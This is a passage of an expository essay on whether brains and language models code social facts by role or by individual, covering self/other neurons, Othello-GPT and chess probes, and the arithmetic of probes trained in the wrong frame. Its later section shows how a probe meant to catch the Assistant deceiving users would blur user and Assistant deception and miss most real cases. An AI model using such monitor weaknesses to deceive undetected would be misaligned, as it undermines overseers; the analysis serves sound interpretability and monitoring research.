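The participant's team happened to come first, so the first row answers the team decision by showing that they lead by 3. Subtracting the second row from the first and halving the result compares the participant with the first opponent. This gives (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1, which matches the direct comparison, 3 − 4. Any decision in the task needs at most two of the first three rows. The total doesn't help with any decision, because giving every player an extra point would raise it by four without changing any comparison.

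If the same players appear in the order self 3, first opponent 4, second opponent 1, partner 5, the weights [1 1 −1 −1] give 3 + 4 − 1 − 5 = 1. This compares two mixed pairs, which is not relevant to any question in the task. The team difference is still 3, but it is now in the third row (3 − 4 − 1 + 5). A result such as "the first two players beat the last two by 3" therefore doesn't identify the players unless one knows the order in which they appeared.

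Wittmann and colleagues found both kinds of code. At the end of the sequence, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring cingulate cortex tracked all three of the useful comparisons and showed no sign of tracking the total. This held after they had allowed for any effects of the players' identities. The same area also carried a signal for the participant's own position in the sequence, which is part of what the conversion requires. Later in the trial, activity tracked the participant's own score in one region during decisions about themselves, and the partner's score in a higher region during decisions about the partner. In Nicolle and colleagues' terms both scores were executed, since each fed into the choice at hand, so a code for roles alone would not predict this split. (Scores are not values, however, and lower down, in the ventromedial region, activity did track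 the value of the chosen option regardless of whose scores produced it.)

Participants' mistakes are also evidence for the order-based code. When they made decisions about themselves, a high score for their partner made them more likely to engage, although that score was irrelevant. In the example above, a participant facing the first opponent is one point behind and should avoid, but the team's lead of 3 favours engaging. In a behavioural experiment with 795 people, those who sometimes had to compare whole teams did slightly better on their first decision about a single pair than those who had practised only pairs. This difference is hard to explain if people simply remember four separate scores.

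Wittmann and colleagues describe the order-based effects in the brain as numerically small, and the effects may not be specifically social. In a version of the experiment with 32 people, finger taps replaced the players' scores. The advantage for "self" disappeared, but the order-based signals remained. The brain may therefore use this code for any four numbers it has to compare, much as a language model can keep track of characters by the order in which a text mentions them.

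### Neurons for self and other

Both studies used fMRI, which measures many thousands of neurons at once, as the McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans* (2021) points out. If half the neurons in a region fire more as a person's own reward grows and the other half fire less, their total barely changes. Kennerley, Behrens and Wallis found this kind of cancellation in *Double dissociation of value computations in orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate neurons*. Many prefrontal neurons coded the value of the chosen option, but averaging across the population removed the signal. So although Nicolle and colleagues found no gradient from self to other, there may still be neurons devoted to one or the other.

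Recordings from monkeys show that such neurons exist, and also how easily one can misread them. Chang, Gariépy and Platt (2013), in *Neuronal reference frames for social decisions in primate frontal cortex*, let a monkey decide whether juice went to itself, to another monkey or to nobody. Simplified to "fires" and "quiet", the main types of neuron behaved like this:

| Juice goes to | Orbitofrontal cortex | Cingulate sulcus | Cingulate gyrus, type 1 | Cingulate gyrus, type 2 |
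|---|---|---|---|---|
| the monkey itself | fires | quiet | quiet | fires |
| the other monkey | quiet | fires | fires | fires |
| nobody | quiet | fires | quiet | quiet |

One neuron in the cingulate sulcus fires just as much when neither monkey gets juice as when the other monkey does, so it signals that its own monkey got none. Without the last row, where neither monkey gets juice, the neuron would seem to respond to the other monkey's reward. *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* (Ferrucci, Nougaret and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to explain why an experiment needs all three outcomes.

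Steve Chang built on these results in *Coordinate transformation approach to social interactions*, where he proposes to describe social neurons by their frame, as researchers do with spatial ones. A neuron can be self-centred, other-centred or "both-centred". In his model, the brain starts with a signal that belongs to nobody in particular, such as "juice is coming", and multiplies it by a gain that depends on what the animal wants for itself or for the other. A both-centred neuron combines the results with separate weights. Reduced to its simplest form, its response is

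response = W_S × own reward + W_O × other's reward

The neuron responds equally to either monkey's juice when the weights are equal, and more strongly to its own monkey's juice when W_S is larger. Chang also expects to find intermediate frames, as in the parietal cortex. He says this is an analogy, since nothing in social thought corresponds to a patch of the visual field. The analogy is useful because it suggests experiments that vary who gets the reward while keeping everything else the same.

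Some neurons combine actor and action in a way that a sum of separate actor and action signals cannot describe. *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others' choices* describes experiments in which a monkey and a human took turns choosing a target on a touchscreen. Certain neurons fired faster before the monkey chose the right-hand target and before the human chose the left-hand one. If such a neuron fired ten times a second in those two cases and four times a second in the other two, its average across both actors would be seven for either side, and a researcher who pooled the trials would conclude that its firing doesn't depend on the side. Its response depends on the product of side and actor, so a researcher can read the side from it only by knowing whose turn it is.

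Researchers can also miss neurons that code for others because of how they select which neurons to test. Ferrucci and colleagues discuss an experiment on the dorsal premotor cortex in which monkeys either moved a cursor or watched a computer move it. Of the neurons with a preferred direction, 84 per cent had the same preference in both conditions. This suggests that the region hardly distinguishes self from other, but the researchers had tested only neurons with a preference during the monkey's own movements, so they could not have found any that respond only to others. The touchscreen task used a human partner and had no such restriction, and only a small number of neurons in this region coded the target for both actors. The partner also matters, since in another experiment most neurons that responded to a partner's actions fired less when a film replaced the live partner.

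The clearest human evidence comes from *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2021), which recorded from 212 neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex of 11 people. The participants heard short stories and answered questions about them. In one story, Tom sees a jar on a table and leaves the room, the jar moves to a cupboard, and the participants had to say where Tom thinks it is. The activity of 49 neurons predicted whether the other person's belief was true or false, and a decoder that combined them was right 78 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, four people judged whether their own imagined beliefs were true or false. The neurons that predicted other people's beliefs did no better than chance on this task (49 per cent accuracy), while a largely separate group distinguished people's own true beliefs from their false ones.

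This separates self from other at the level of single neurons, in the same broad region where Nicolle and colleagues saw the two swap. Noritake and Isoda, in *The macaque medial prefrontal cortex simultaneously represents self and others' reward prediction*, report a similar separation in monkeys for the gap between expected and actual rewards, although Nicolle and colleagues doubt that monkeys have an exact counterpart of the human region. These findings don't show that any of the neurons code for particular people. The other person in Jamali and colleagues' stories kept changing, so the neurons they recorded respond to "somebody else", which is a role. Recordings also can't show whether a "self" neuron stands for a role or for a fixed individual, because the owner of the brain is always the same individual. In a language model, role and individual can vary separately, since one network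 processes the words of both speakers.

Recordings can test whether neurons distinguish one "other" from another when both hold the same role. Di Bello, Falcone and Genovesio (2024), in *Simultaneous oscillatory encoding of “hot” and “cold” information during social interactions*, had two monkeys play the touchscreen game with two different people, both of whom nearly always chose correctly. Electrical rhythms in the medial prefrontal cortex differed between acting and watching but not between the two people. These rhythms pool the activity of many neurons, though, and the comparison rests on only 20 sessions. In a single-neuron experiment described by Massachusetts General Hospital (2021), three monkeys sat around a rotating table and took turns offering a slice of apple to one of the other two. Neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex did carry information about which monkey was involved,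 and also about how the animals had treated each other before.

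## Othello-GPT: a board coded as mine and yours

Board games offer a simple test of whether a network codes by person or by role, because one network can learn to play both sides. In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on game transcripts and looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

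### Probes for black and white

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each activation contains 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that players can move to (the four central squares are full from the start). A transcript is a list of these squares, with no record of who played where and no indication that there is a board. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the model to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02 per cent).

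To test whether the model tracks the board, the researchers trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe mislabelled about 20.4 per cent of squares, only slightly better than the 27 to 29 per cent for linear probes on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, mislabelled only 1.7 per cent of squares in the trained model but about 25 per cent or more in the random one, so the probes were not simply working out the board from the moves on their own.

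Li and colleagues then adjusted the model's activations until the non-linear probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, it made 2.68. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach. They concluded that the model represents the board and uses that representation, but that the encoding appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

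### Probes for mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but relabelled the discs, calling those of the player to move "mine" and those of the opponent "yours". The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly at eight depths, from the bottom of the model (1) to the top (8).

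| Depth | Linear probe for colour | Non-linear probe for colour | Linear probe for mine and yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | – | 90.9 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Always guessing the likeliest state of a square at that point in the game gives 61.8 per cent accuracy. The linear colour probe never gets far above that, because the same weights must work on both players' turns, while the colour that counts as "mine" changes each turn. Li and colleagues' own linear probes scored slightly higher, at 77 to 80 per cent. With relative labels, a linear probe beat the non-linear colour probe at every depth where both have a score.

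The new directions also made editing much easier. Li and colleagues had used repeated small adjustments guided by their probe. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no intervention.

Some of the model's first-layer attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, fit this account. One group uses only moves by the player about to move, and another uses only the opponent's. Since players alternate, each of these heads uses every second move in the transcript, and the selection shifts by one when the turn passes. The model can therefore separate the two players' moves without representing which player is black.

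Li and colleagues were right that the model represents the board and that this representation affects its moves, but they were wrong about the form of the code. A non-linear probe can recover colour by combining ownership with whose turn it is, and theirs probably did this. If they had used only linear probes, they might have concluded that the model has little or no representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white are the obvious categories to anyone looking at the board. They add that whether a code is linear depends on what one chooses to measure. For example, a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects is non-linear as a code for distance but linear as a code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

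The board representation does not explain all of the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model must also use shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these become possible when few squares are empty. Even so, editing the board representation in late positions reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

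### What later Othello studies add

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the comparison and got almost the same scores for the mine-and-yours probe at each layer, from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent. This probe even worked on a single-layer model.

Nanda and colleagues' probe has 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that these directions share a simpler structure. Their probe has one list of numbers for each square and one for each state, and multiplies the two together. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with little more than half as many weights as Nanda's. Two numbers were enough to describe a state, and these separated empty squares from full ones and "mine" from "yours". They call the board code egocentric, but only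 the code for who owns a disc is. Square D3 is the same square whoever is to move, so the model's code for places is absolute. As with the neurons that Yang and Gu recorded, one has to specify the frame separately for each variable.

A model could keep a second copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for one by removing from the activations the directions used by a probe with 99.4 per cent accuracy, then training a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33 per cent, no better than chance with three labels. The first probe was so accurate that it must have used relative labels, and these would miss a second copy coded by colour, just as colour labels miss the relative copy. The main evidence against a colour copy is therefore still the low score of the linear colour probe.

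The activations also contain information about what the other player could do. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. Linear probes could distinguish all three from legal moves and from one another. A relative board contains enough information to do this, because swapping "mine" and "yours" gives the opponent's view.

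Yuan and Søgaard doubted probing itself, since probes can pick up accidental correlations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they trained seven language models on Othello, including seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Mistral. With enough random games, each made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. They looked for a mapping that would align one model's activations with another's, instead of probing for the board. The aligned activations had similarities of 0.73 to 0.97 on random games, where 1 is a perfect match. They consider this stronger evidence than probes that language models learn the board. But the models in this comparison had seen only 20,000 games, and 27 to 38 per cent of their top predictions were still illegal. The comparison also can't show which reference frame the models use, because two models could match whether both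 code discs by owner or both by colour.

### Do chess models need the same labels?

The evidence from chess is less clear. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on 16 million human games and used Nanda and colleagues' relative labels. The best linear probes identified the contents of a square 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for probes on a network with random weights. Karvonen also used the probes to delete a piece from the model's representation of the board, which raised the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board from about 41 to 92 per cent.

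These results don't show which of the two frames the model uses, though, because Karvonen trained one set of probes on white's moves and another on black's, so "mine" always refers to the same colour within each set. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) nevertheless cites this work for the claim that linear probes on chess models succeed with "mine" and "yours" and fail with "white" and "black". The measurements it describes come only from points where white is about to move, so "mine" again always means white.

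Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used colour labels and a single set of probes for both players' turns. In 12 chess models trained only to predict moves, linear probes got 82 to 97 per cent of squares right. Empty squares, which are common and easy to recognise, raise that figure, and on squares with pieces the range was 56 to 93 per cent. When the researchers trained another 12 models both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear colour probe, accuracy rose to between 98 and 100 per cent. This shows that a model can carry a linear colour code if trained to, but not that it would develop one without that training.

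The first result is harder to interpret. A probe can guess colour fairly well from location, because chess pieces never change colour and many stay on their own side of the board for much of the game. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the board their probes read had little to do with the models' choice of move. The change in activations that would improve the board reading was almost at right angles to the change that would improve the predicted move. Settling the question would require trying both kinds of label on the same chess model, with one set of probes for both players' turns, and then steering with each.

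### The argument from shared rules

In hindsight, Nanda and colleagues write, the relative code is sensible because Othello is symmetric. This suggests a more general argument for expecting relative codes in language models:

1. What comes next depends on a fact through its relation to whoever acts next.
2. The same rules apply to everybody who might act next.
3. If the model describes facts relative to whoever acts next, one set of weights can therefore serve all roles.
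4. Training finds this saving.

If square D3 is empty, D4 holds an enemy disc and D5 holds one of the player's own, the player can legally move to D3. This is a single pattern in relative terms (D3 empty, D4 yours, D5 mine), but two patterns in terms of colour, one for black's turn and one for white's. Across all starting squares, directions and lengths, there are 1,036 lines along which a new disc could trap others, so a model with a colour code would need to handle 2,072 patterns. It could instead store colours and convert them to ownership before applying the rules, but it would then have a relative code at a later layer.

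In a relative code, every "mine" becomes "yours" when the turn passes, so a person who kept track of the board this way would have to relabel every disc after every move. Othello-GPT doesn't have to, because it is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. At each token it computes new activations from the transcript so far instead of updating a stored board, and it can do this from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

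The first step of the argument holds in Othello because the model predicts only moves. If the transcripts sometimes included the score, such as "black 20, white 14", the model would need colours to predict it. Predicting ordinary text often requires this kind of information, for example when a narrator describes a character by name.

A model that uses the same weights for every role also has to work out whose turn it is. In Othello, it can usually tell from the position in the transcript, and in a chat, special markers show where each turn begins. In a novel with long stretches of unattributed dialogue, the model has to infer who is speaking, and a relative code can only be as reliable as that inference.

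The clearest evidence about whether models learn the more economical relative code comes from one small model trained on 20 million random games. Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried the same techniques on a model trained on games between people. Cao and colleagues describe a related finding that a model trained on championship games can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 human games, which Karvonen suspects was too few. A model may therefore need a lot of data, as well as a symmetric game, to learn a clean relative representation of the board.

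### An Othello with different rules for each colour

The rules may differ between roles. In a variant of Othello, for example, black could follow the usual rules while white could move to any empty square next to a white disc. Both rules are still easy to state in terms of "mine" and "yours", but the model can no longer use the same weights to find legal moves for both players. It needs to represent whose turn it is in absolute terms so that it can apply the right rule. For finding legal moves, a colour code would now work about as well as a relative one. If both players still flipped trapped discs in the same way, a relative code would keep its advantage for flipping. A model trained on this game should therefore use relative coding where the players' rules agree and an additional signal for black or white where they differ.

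The closest experiment is *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which varied the rules between games instead of between players. The researchers trained one model on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which only the outermost two trapped discs change colour, and used "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels throughout. The model represented the board in nearly the same way for both games. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, and steering with one game's directions worked almost as well on the other. The differences were mostly on squares where the two rule sets often produce different results.

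A separate signal indicated which game was being played and became strong around the middle layers. Chawla and colleagues steered this signal on openings that fit both games and looked at the moves legal in only one of them. Without steering, 48 per cent of the model's probability on those moves went to the ones legal in standard Othello. Steering in one direction raised this share to 68 per cent, and steering in the other lowered it to 1 per cent.

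This kind of mixture, with one shared board and a signal that selects the rules, is what the argument predicts for an Othello with unequal players. But in each of Chawla and colleagues' games, black and white followed the same rules, so ownership stayed useful. Their model also had to infer the game from the moves, whereas a model of unequal players could tell whose turn it was from the start. The result changed when they paired standard Othello with a much more different game. On openings that were legal in both games but almost always came from standard Othello, the model kept an accurate board for standard Othello (about 99 per cent) and a poor one for the other game (67 per cent).

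Ordinary chess already has a small asymmetry of this kind. White's pawns move up the board and black's move down, so "my pawn on e4" doesn't determine where the pawn can go unless we also know which colour is "mine". Colour is therefore more useful to a chess model with absolute codes for squares than it is to Othello-GPT. This may partly explain why Balogh and Jelasity's colour probes did as well as they did, although their experiments can't separate this effect from that of location.

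### Chat models and models with room for both codes

A language model's first stage of training resembles standard Othello in that the model learns to predict everyone's words, and much of what it learns applies to any speaker. For example, an angry person tends to write angrily, whether they are a customer or a villain in a novel. Developers then train a chat model further to play the Assistant, which makes the roles unequal. The Assistant is supposed to refuse certain requests and stay polite when insulted, but the user has no such obligations. By analogy with the unequal Othello, one would expect the model to keep the relative codes from the first stage for whatever speakers still have in common, and to add a signal specific to the Assistant.

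The second stage may do little to favour one frame over the other. Developers often score the model only on the Assistant's replies, where "the present speaker" and "the Assistant" are the same. Training could then strengthen a code for either without distinguishing between them, much as Karvonen's separate probes could not distinguish "mine" from "white". The two codes would differ only when the model reads the user's words or writes dialogue for other characters.

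A large model might keep both the relative and the absolute code. A large chat model's activations contain several thousand numbers, so it has less need for the space that a relative code saves. But Othello-GPT also had space for both. Its relative board takes up at most 128 of 512 dimensions, two for each square, and adding the colour of every disc would take another 64. It still did not develop a colour code that a linear probe could read, presumably because colour doesn't help predict moves. For a large model, it therefore matters more whether both codes help predict its training text. They do for ordinary text, which contains both replies and narration. If a model keeps both codes for a concept in linear form, a probe in either frame can find the concept, as with the gain-field neurons that support both eye-centred and head-centred readings.

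## How a probe in the wrong frame fails: the arithmetic

Suppose a model stores a concept only in relative terms and a researcher trains a probe on absolute labels. The probe may score 50 per cent, as if the model lacked the concept, or it may score 80 or 95 per cent and still be wrong on the cases that matter. The score depends on what else the activations contain and on whose turns the data come from. We can calculate it using a *role variable*, the fact that converts a relative code into an absolute one, such as whose turn it is.

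### Cancellation

Take one disc in a game of Othello. Let m = +1 if it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and m = −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). The role variable p is +1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. If c = +1 stands for a black disc and c = −1 for a white one, then c = m × p:

| | Black to move (p = +1) | White to move (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **"Mine" (m = +1)** | black | white |
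| **"Yours" (m = −1)** | white | black |

Suppose that the activation holds m on one direction and p on another, and nothing else that bears on colour. Whatever weights a linear probe gives to the individual numbers, its score then comes down to

score = αm + βp + γ

where γ is a constant. A least-squares probe picks the α, β and γ that make the average of (c − score)² as small as possible. If the four cells of the table are equally common, m, p and c each average zero. So does the product of any two of them, because it equals the third (c × m = p, for example). When we multiply out the square, all the cross terms therefore disappear:

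average error = 1 + α² + β² + γ²

Any weight other than zero increases the error, so the fitted probe has all three weights at zero and performs at chance. The best weight for m would be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns, and the two cancel. Subtracting the average activation for white discs from the average for black discs also fails, because the two averages are the same. Logistic regression, another common method, gives zero weights too.

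Some weighted sums do beat guessing. For example, m + p − 1 is positive only in the top-left cell, so it labels that cell black and the others white, which is right in three cases out of four. As in the gain-field example, no weighted sum gets all four right, because its totals over the two diagonals are always equal. Least squares does not find the three-out-of-four solution because it minimises the squared size of the errors, not their number. The average squared error of m + p − 1 is 4, compared with 1 for a probe that always gives zero.

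The linear colour probes for Othello-GPT also reached about 75 per cent, but the match is a coincidence. They classified squares as black, white or empty, and an empty square is empty in both frames. Averaged over a game of 60 moves, about 46 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would score 46 + 27 = 73 per cent. If it got three discs in four right, it would score about 87 per cent, so the colour probes were close to guessing the colour of the discs.

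In a small dataset, cancellation can even push a score below 50 per cent. Say there are 400 discs, 100 from each cell, and a random 320 are used for training. By chance, m might equal c in 164 of these and differ in the other 156. A probe fitted to this slight imbalance will predict c from m, but m equals c in only 36 of the remaining 80 discs, so the probe scores 45 per cent on the test.

### Inversion

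If 80 per cent of the data instead come from black's turns, with "mine" and "yours" still equally common on each player's turns, the average of c × m, which is the average of p, rises from zero to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Least squares then gives α = 0.6 and leaves the other two weights at zero, so the probe's prediction of colour depends only on ownership.

| Where the researcher tests the probe | Score |
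|---|---|
| the same mixture as in training | 80% |
| both players' turns equally | 50% |
| black's turns only | 100% |
| white's turns only | 0% |

Testing on held-out examples from the same source, the usual check, gives the first of these scores and suggests a decent but imperfect colour probe. If all the training data came from black's turns, this check would give 100 per cent. Only separate scores for each role reveal the problem. A score of zero is as informative as a perfect one, because it means the probe reads something that determines the label exactly.

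Chat data easily produce this imbalance. A probe for "the Assistant is angry" that is trained only on the Assistant's replies could equally well learn "the current speaker is angry". If it learned the second, it would classify every angry user as an angry Assistant when applied to the user's messages.

### Blurring

A disc that isn't mine is yours, but in a conversation both parties can be angry or neither. Let a be the present speaker's value, +1 for angry and −1 for calm, and let b be the other speaker's. The role variable p is now +1 on the Assistant's turns and −1 on the user's. The Assistant's own value t equals a on its own turns and b on the user's, or in one formula:

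t = (a + b)/2 + p(a − b)/2

Suppose the activation holds a, b and p on separate directions. Sofroniew and colleagues found roughly this arrangement for the two speakers' emotions. A linear probe can compute the first half of the formula, which is a weighted sum of a and b, but not the second half, which is a product. If all three variables are balanced and independent, the product is uncorrelated with each of them, so a least-squares probe recovers only (a + b)/2. The probe was trained on the label "the Assistant is angry", but it measures the amount of anger in the conversation, regardless of who is angry.

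This score has a variance of ½ and the target has a variance of 1, so their correlation is √½, or about 0.71. The probe is right when both parties are angry or both are calm, but when they differ, a and b cancel and the probe does no better than chance.

Since moods in real conversations tend to match, the overall figures can look much better than that:

| Turns on which the two moods match | Correlation with the target | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy when the moods differ |
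|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 75% | 0.875 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 90% | 0.98 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 95% | 0.995 | 50% |

Few researchers would look for a fault in a probe with an AUROC of 0.995.

The problem is more serious for a concept such as "the Assistant is deceiving the user". A blurred probe would respond to deception by either party. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 conversations. In 200 of them the user lies to an honest Assistant, for instance by posing as a doctor, and in ten others the Assistant lies to an honest user. The probe gives both groups the same middling score. A threshold low enough to catch the ten also flags the 200, so the Assistant is lying in fewer than one in twenty of the flagged conversations. A higher threshold misses all ten, because the probe then responds only when both parties are lying.

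The company could avoid the blurring by training and reading the probe only on the Assistant's turns, where the two frames agree. But then it couldn't read the Assistant's intentions while the model is still processing the user's message. It also wouldn't know what the probe measures when the Assistant writes lines for a swindler in a story.

### Misplacement

In the cases so far, the activation that the probe reads contains the information. A transformer doesn't have to keep it there, because its attention heads can look up earlier tokens. If the model works out at token 40 that a character is angry, it can leave that information at token 40 until it is needed at token 900. The activation at token 500 may not vary with the character's anger at all. If it doesn't, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can beat chance at that token, and changing the labels doesn't help. Averaging over tokens hides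 the few where the probe works. If the model looks up the anger at 2 per cent of tokens, a probe that is perfect at those tokens and scores 50 per cent elsewhere averages 51 per cent.

Sofroniew and colleagues saw signs of this kind of lookup. They wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and are both mentioned again later. At each person's second mention, sometimes just a neutral word like "her", the direction for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in the later ones. The direction for the other person's emotion stayed weak.

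The researchers trained a probe for a speaker's emotion at every token, but ended up finding it unconvincing. It scored between 39 and 83 per cent on five kinds of held-out dialogue, including ones where the speaker hides the emotion, while guessing among the 15 emotions would give about 7 per cent. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A probe can therefore score well above chance even when there may be no lasting state for it to find.

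### When the wrong frame does no harm

Cancellation and blurring both happen because a linear probe cannot multiply. They disappear if the model has already multiplied m by p and the activation contains an *interaction term*, a part that depends on the product. A colour probe can then put its weight on the direction of that term. Gain fields provide such products in the brain, and neuroscientists call the general property non-linear mixed selectivity. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) describes theories in which this property lets linear readouts decode non-linear functions. For the Assistant's anger, the probe needs the product p(a − b).

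A model can end up with an interaction term without having any use for it. Suppose that ownership lies along a direction u on black's turns and along a slightly different direction u′ on white's turns. Its contribution to the activation is

m(u + u′)/2 + mp(u − u′)/2

and the second part is an interaction term. If u and u′ have the same length and are 11 degrees apart, this part is about a tenth as strong as the first. If there is little noise, a colour probe can reach 100 per cent by giving it a large weight.

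That perfect score would not mean that the model codes discs by colour. If ownership and turn each have a strength of 1 and their product has a strength of 0.1, colour accounts for 0.01 ÷ 2.01, or half a per cent, of the variance in the activations, while ownership accounts for about half. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, recommend a reverse test like this one, which predicts the activations from the labels. In a simulation with two hidden variables, linear probes read both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once it was about a hundred units wide. On the reverse test, the variables explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the untrained network, but over 99 per cent in a network trained, with a penalty on large weights, to output them. However, a model that encodes a variable faithfully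 along a curve also scores low on this test.

A non-linear probe can do the multiplication. A network with two hidden units can compute |m + p| − 1, which equals +1 in the two black cells of the Othello table and −1 in the two white ones. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in grammar, where non-linear probes recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

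*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) sets out the usual objection that a non-linear probe may solve the task itself. In that study, non-linear probes raised accuracy but didn't change the conclusions. The objection is partly right in the Othello example, because the probe does the multiplication and the model may not do it at all.

Using a non-linear probe doesn't prevent inversion either. If all the training data come from one role, p never changes, and m and m × p are the same up to a fixed sign, so the probe can fit the data equally well by learning either one. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a comparable result for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. It combined 16 small neural networks into one probe, trained it on several tasks and tested it on another. The combined probe did no better than linear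 probes with the same training, and worse than linear probes trained on the target task.

### Do language models represent products?

Language models seem to contain many interaction terms, including some with no obvious purpose. Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tried to disprove this but found evidence for it. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If yes is +1 and no is −1, the XOR is the product of the two features with the sign reversed.

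Marks took statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", half of them negated with "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He trained linear probes on the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 at the final full stop. The name and the negation are unrelated, and the model has no evident reason to combine them, yet a linear probe for their XOR was almost perfect. The same was true of other arbitrary pairs, such as the last two words of texts ending in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

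Marks also shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned but keeps their general statistics. Probes could still read each feature separately, but they could not read the XOR, scoring no better than the 75 per cent that a straight cut can achieve. In this model, then, the interaction term depends on training. It is also weaker than the features. When Marks ranked the main patterns of variation in the activations, "not" appeared in the first and "Alice" in the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth.

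Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One reader of Marks's post tested a different model on the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the separate features scored above 90 per cent, but probes for the XOR reached at most 75 per cent, a score possible without an interaction term. Another reader reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR probes beat 75 per cent only at the last layer and at one point in training.

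A reader of the post suggested that a model might compute useless products because of interference. A model packs many features into shared components, so it computes each one slightly differently depending on which others are present. That makes u differ from u′, which is enough for an interaction term. Marks leaned towards the view that the model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with the XOR, and that a probe can add them up. In that case, a probe might find a product that the model doesn't itself represent, much as a chess probe can predict a piece's colour from its location.

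Later theory makes interference more plausible. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a single layer with random weights, if it is wide enough, almost always lets a linear probe read whether any two of its input features are both present. The proof assumes that only a few features are present at a time. For features coded as 0 or 1, a probe can then assemble the XOR as

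XOR = first + second − 2 × both

The theorem concerns clean yes-or-no inputs and gives no guarantee for a layer of any particular width, so it need not conflict with Marks's shuffled model, in which the XOR was not readable. Another reader of the post passed artificial features through ten random layers and could recover XORs only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to detect every pair among 100 inputs, of which three were active at a time. Changing only the final weights was enough to read out an XOR instead, but this took larger weights, about 2.4 times as large overall in the worked example as those for a single input. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, so training will tend to favour the single input where both would fit the data.

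This preference matters because Marks's finding seems to imply that linear probes should rarely generalise. If p = +1 throughout the training data, m and m × p fit the labels equally well. If they are also equally strong in the activations, a probe with a penalty on large weights computes ½m + ½mp. This is zero in the other role, where p = −1, so the probe drops to chance. The same would happen with any feature that is constant in training and changes later, such as the topic of the text. But if m is twice as strong as the product, the probe computes 0.8m + 0.2mp. In the other role this equals 0.6m, which still has the right sign.

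Marks's own probes are consistent with this. A truth probe that he trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred poorly to negated ones. This suggests that truth interacts more strongly with negation than with the speaker. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, credits Bürger and colleagues with showing that truth occupies several dimensions, which models use for both affirmative and negated statements.

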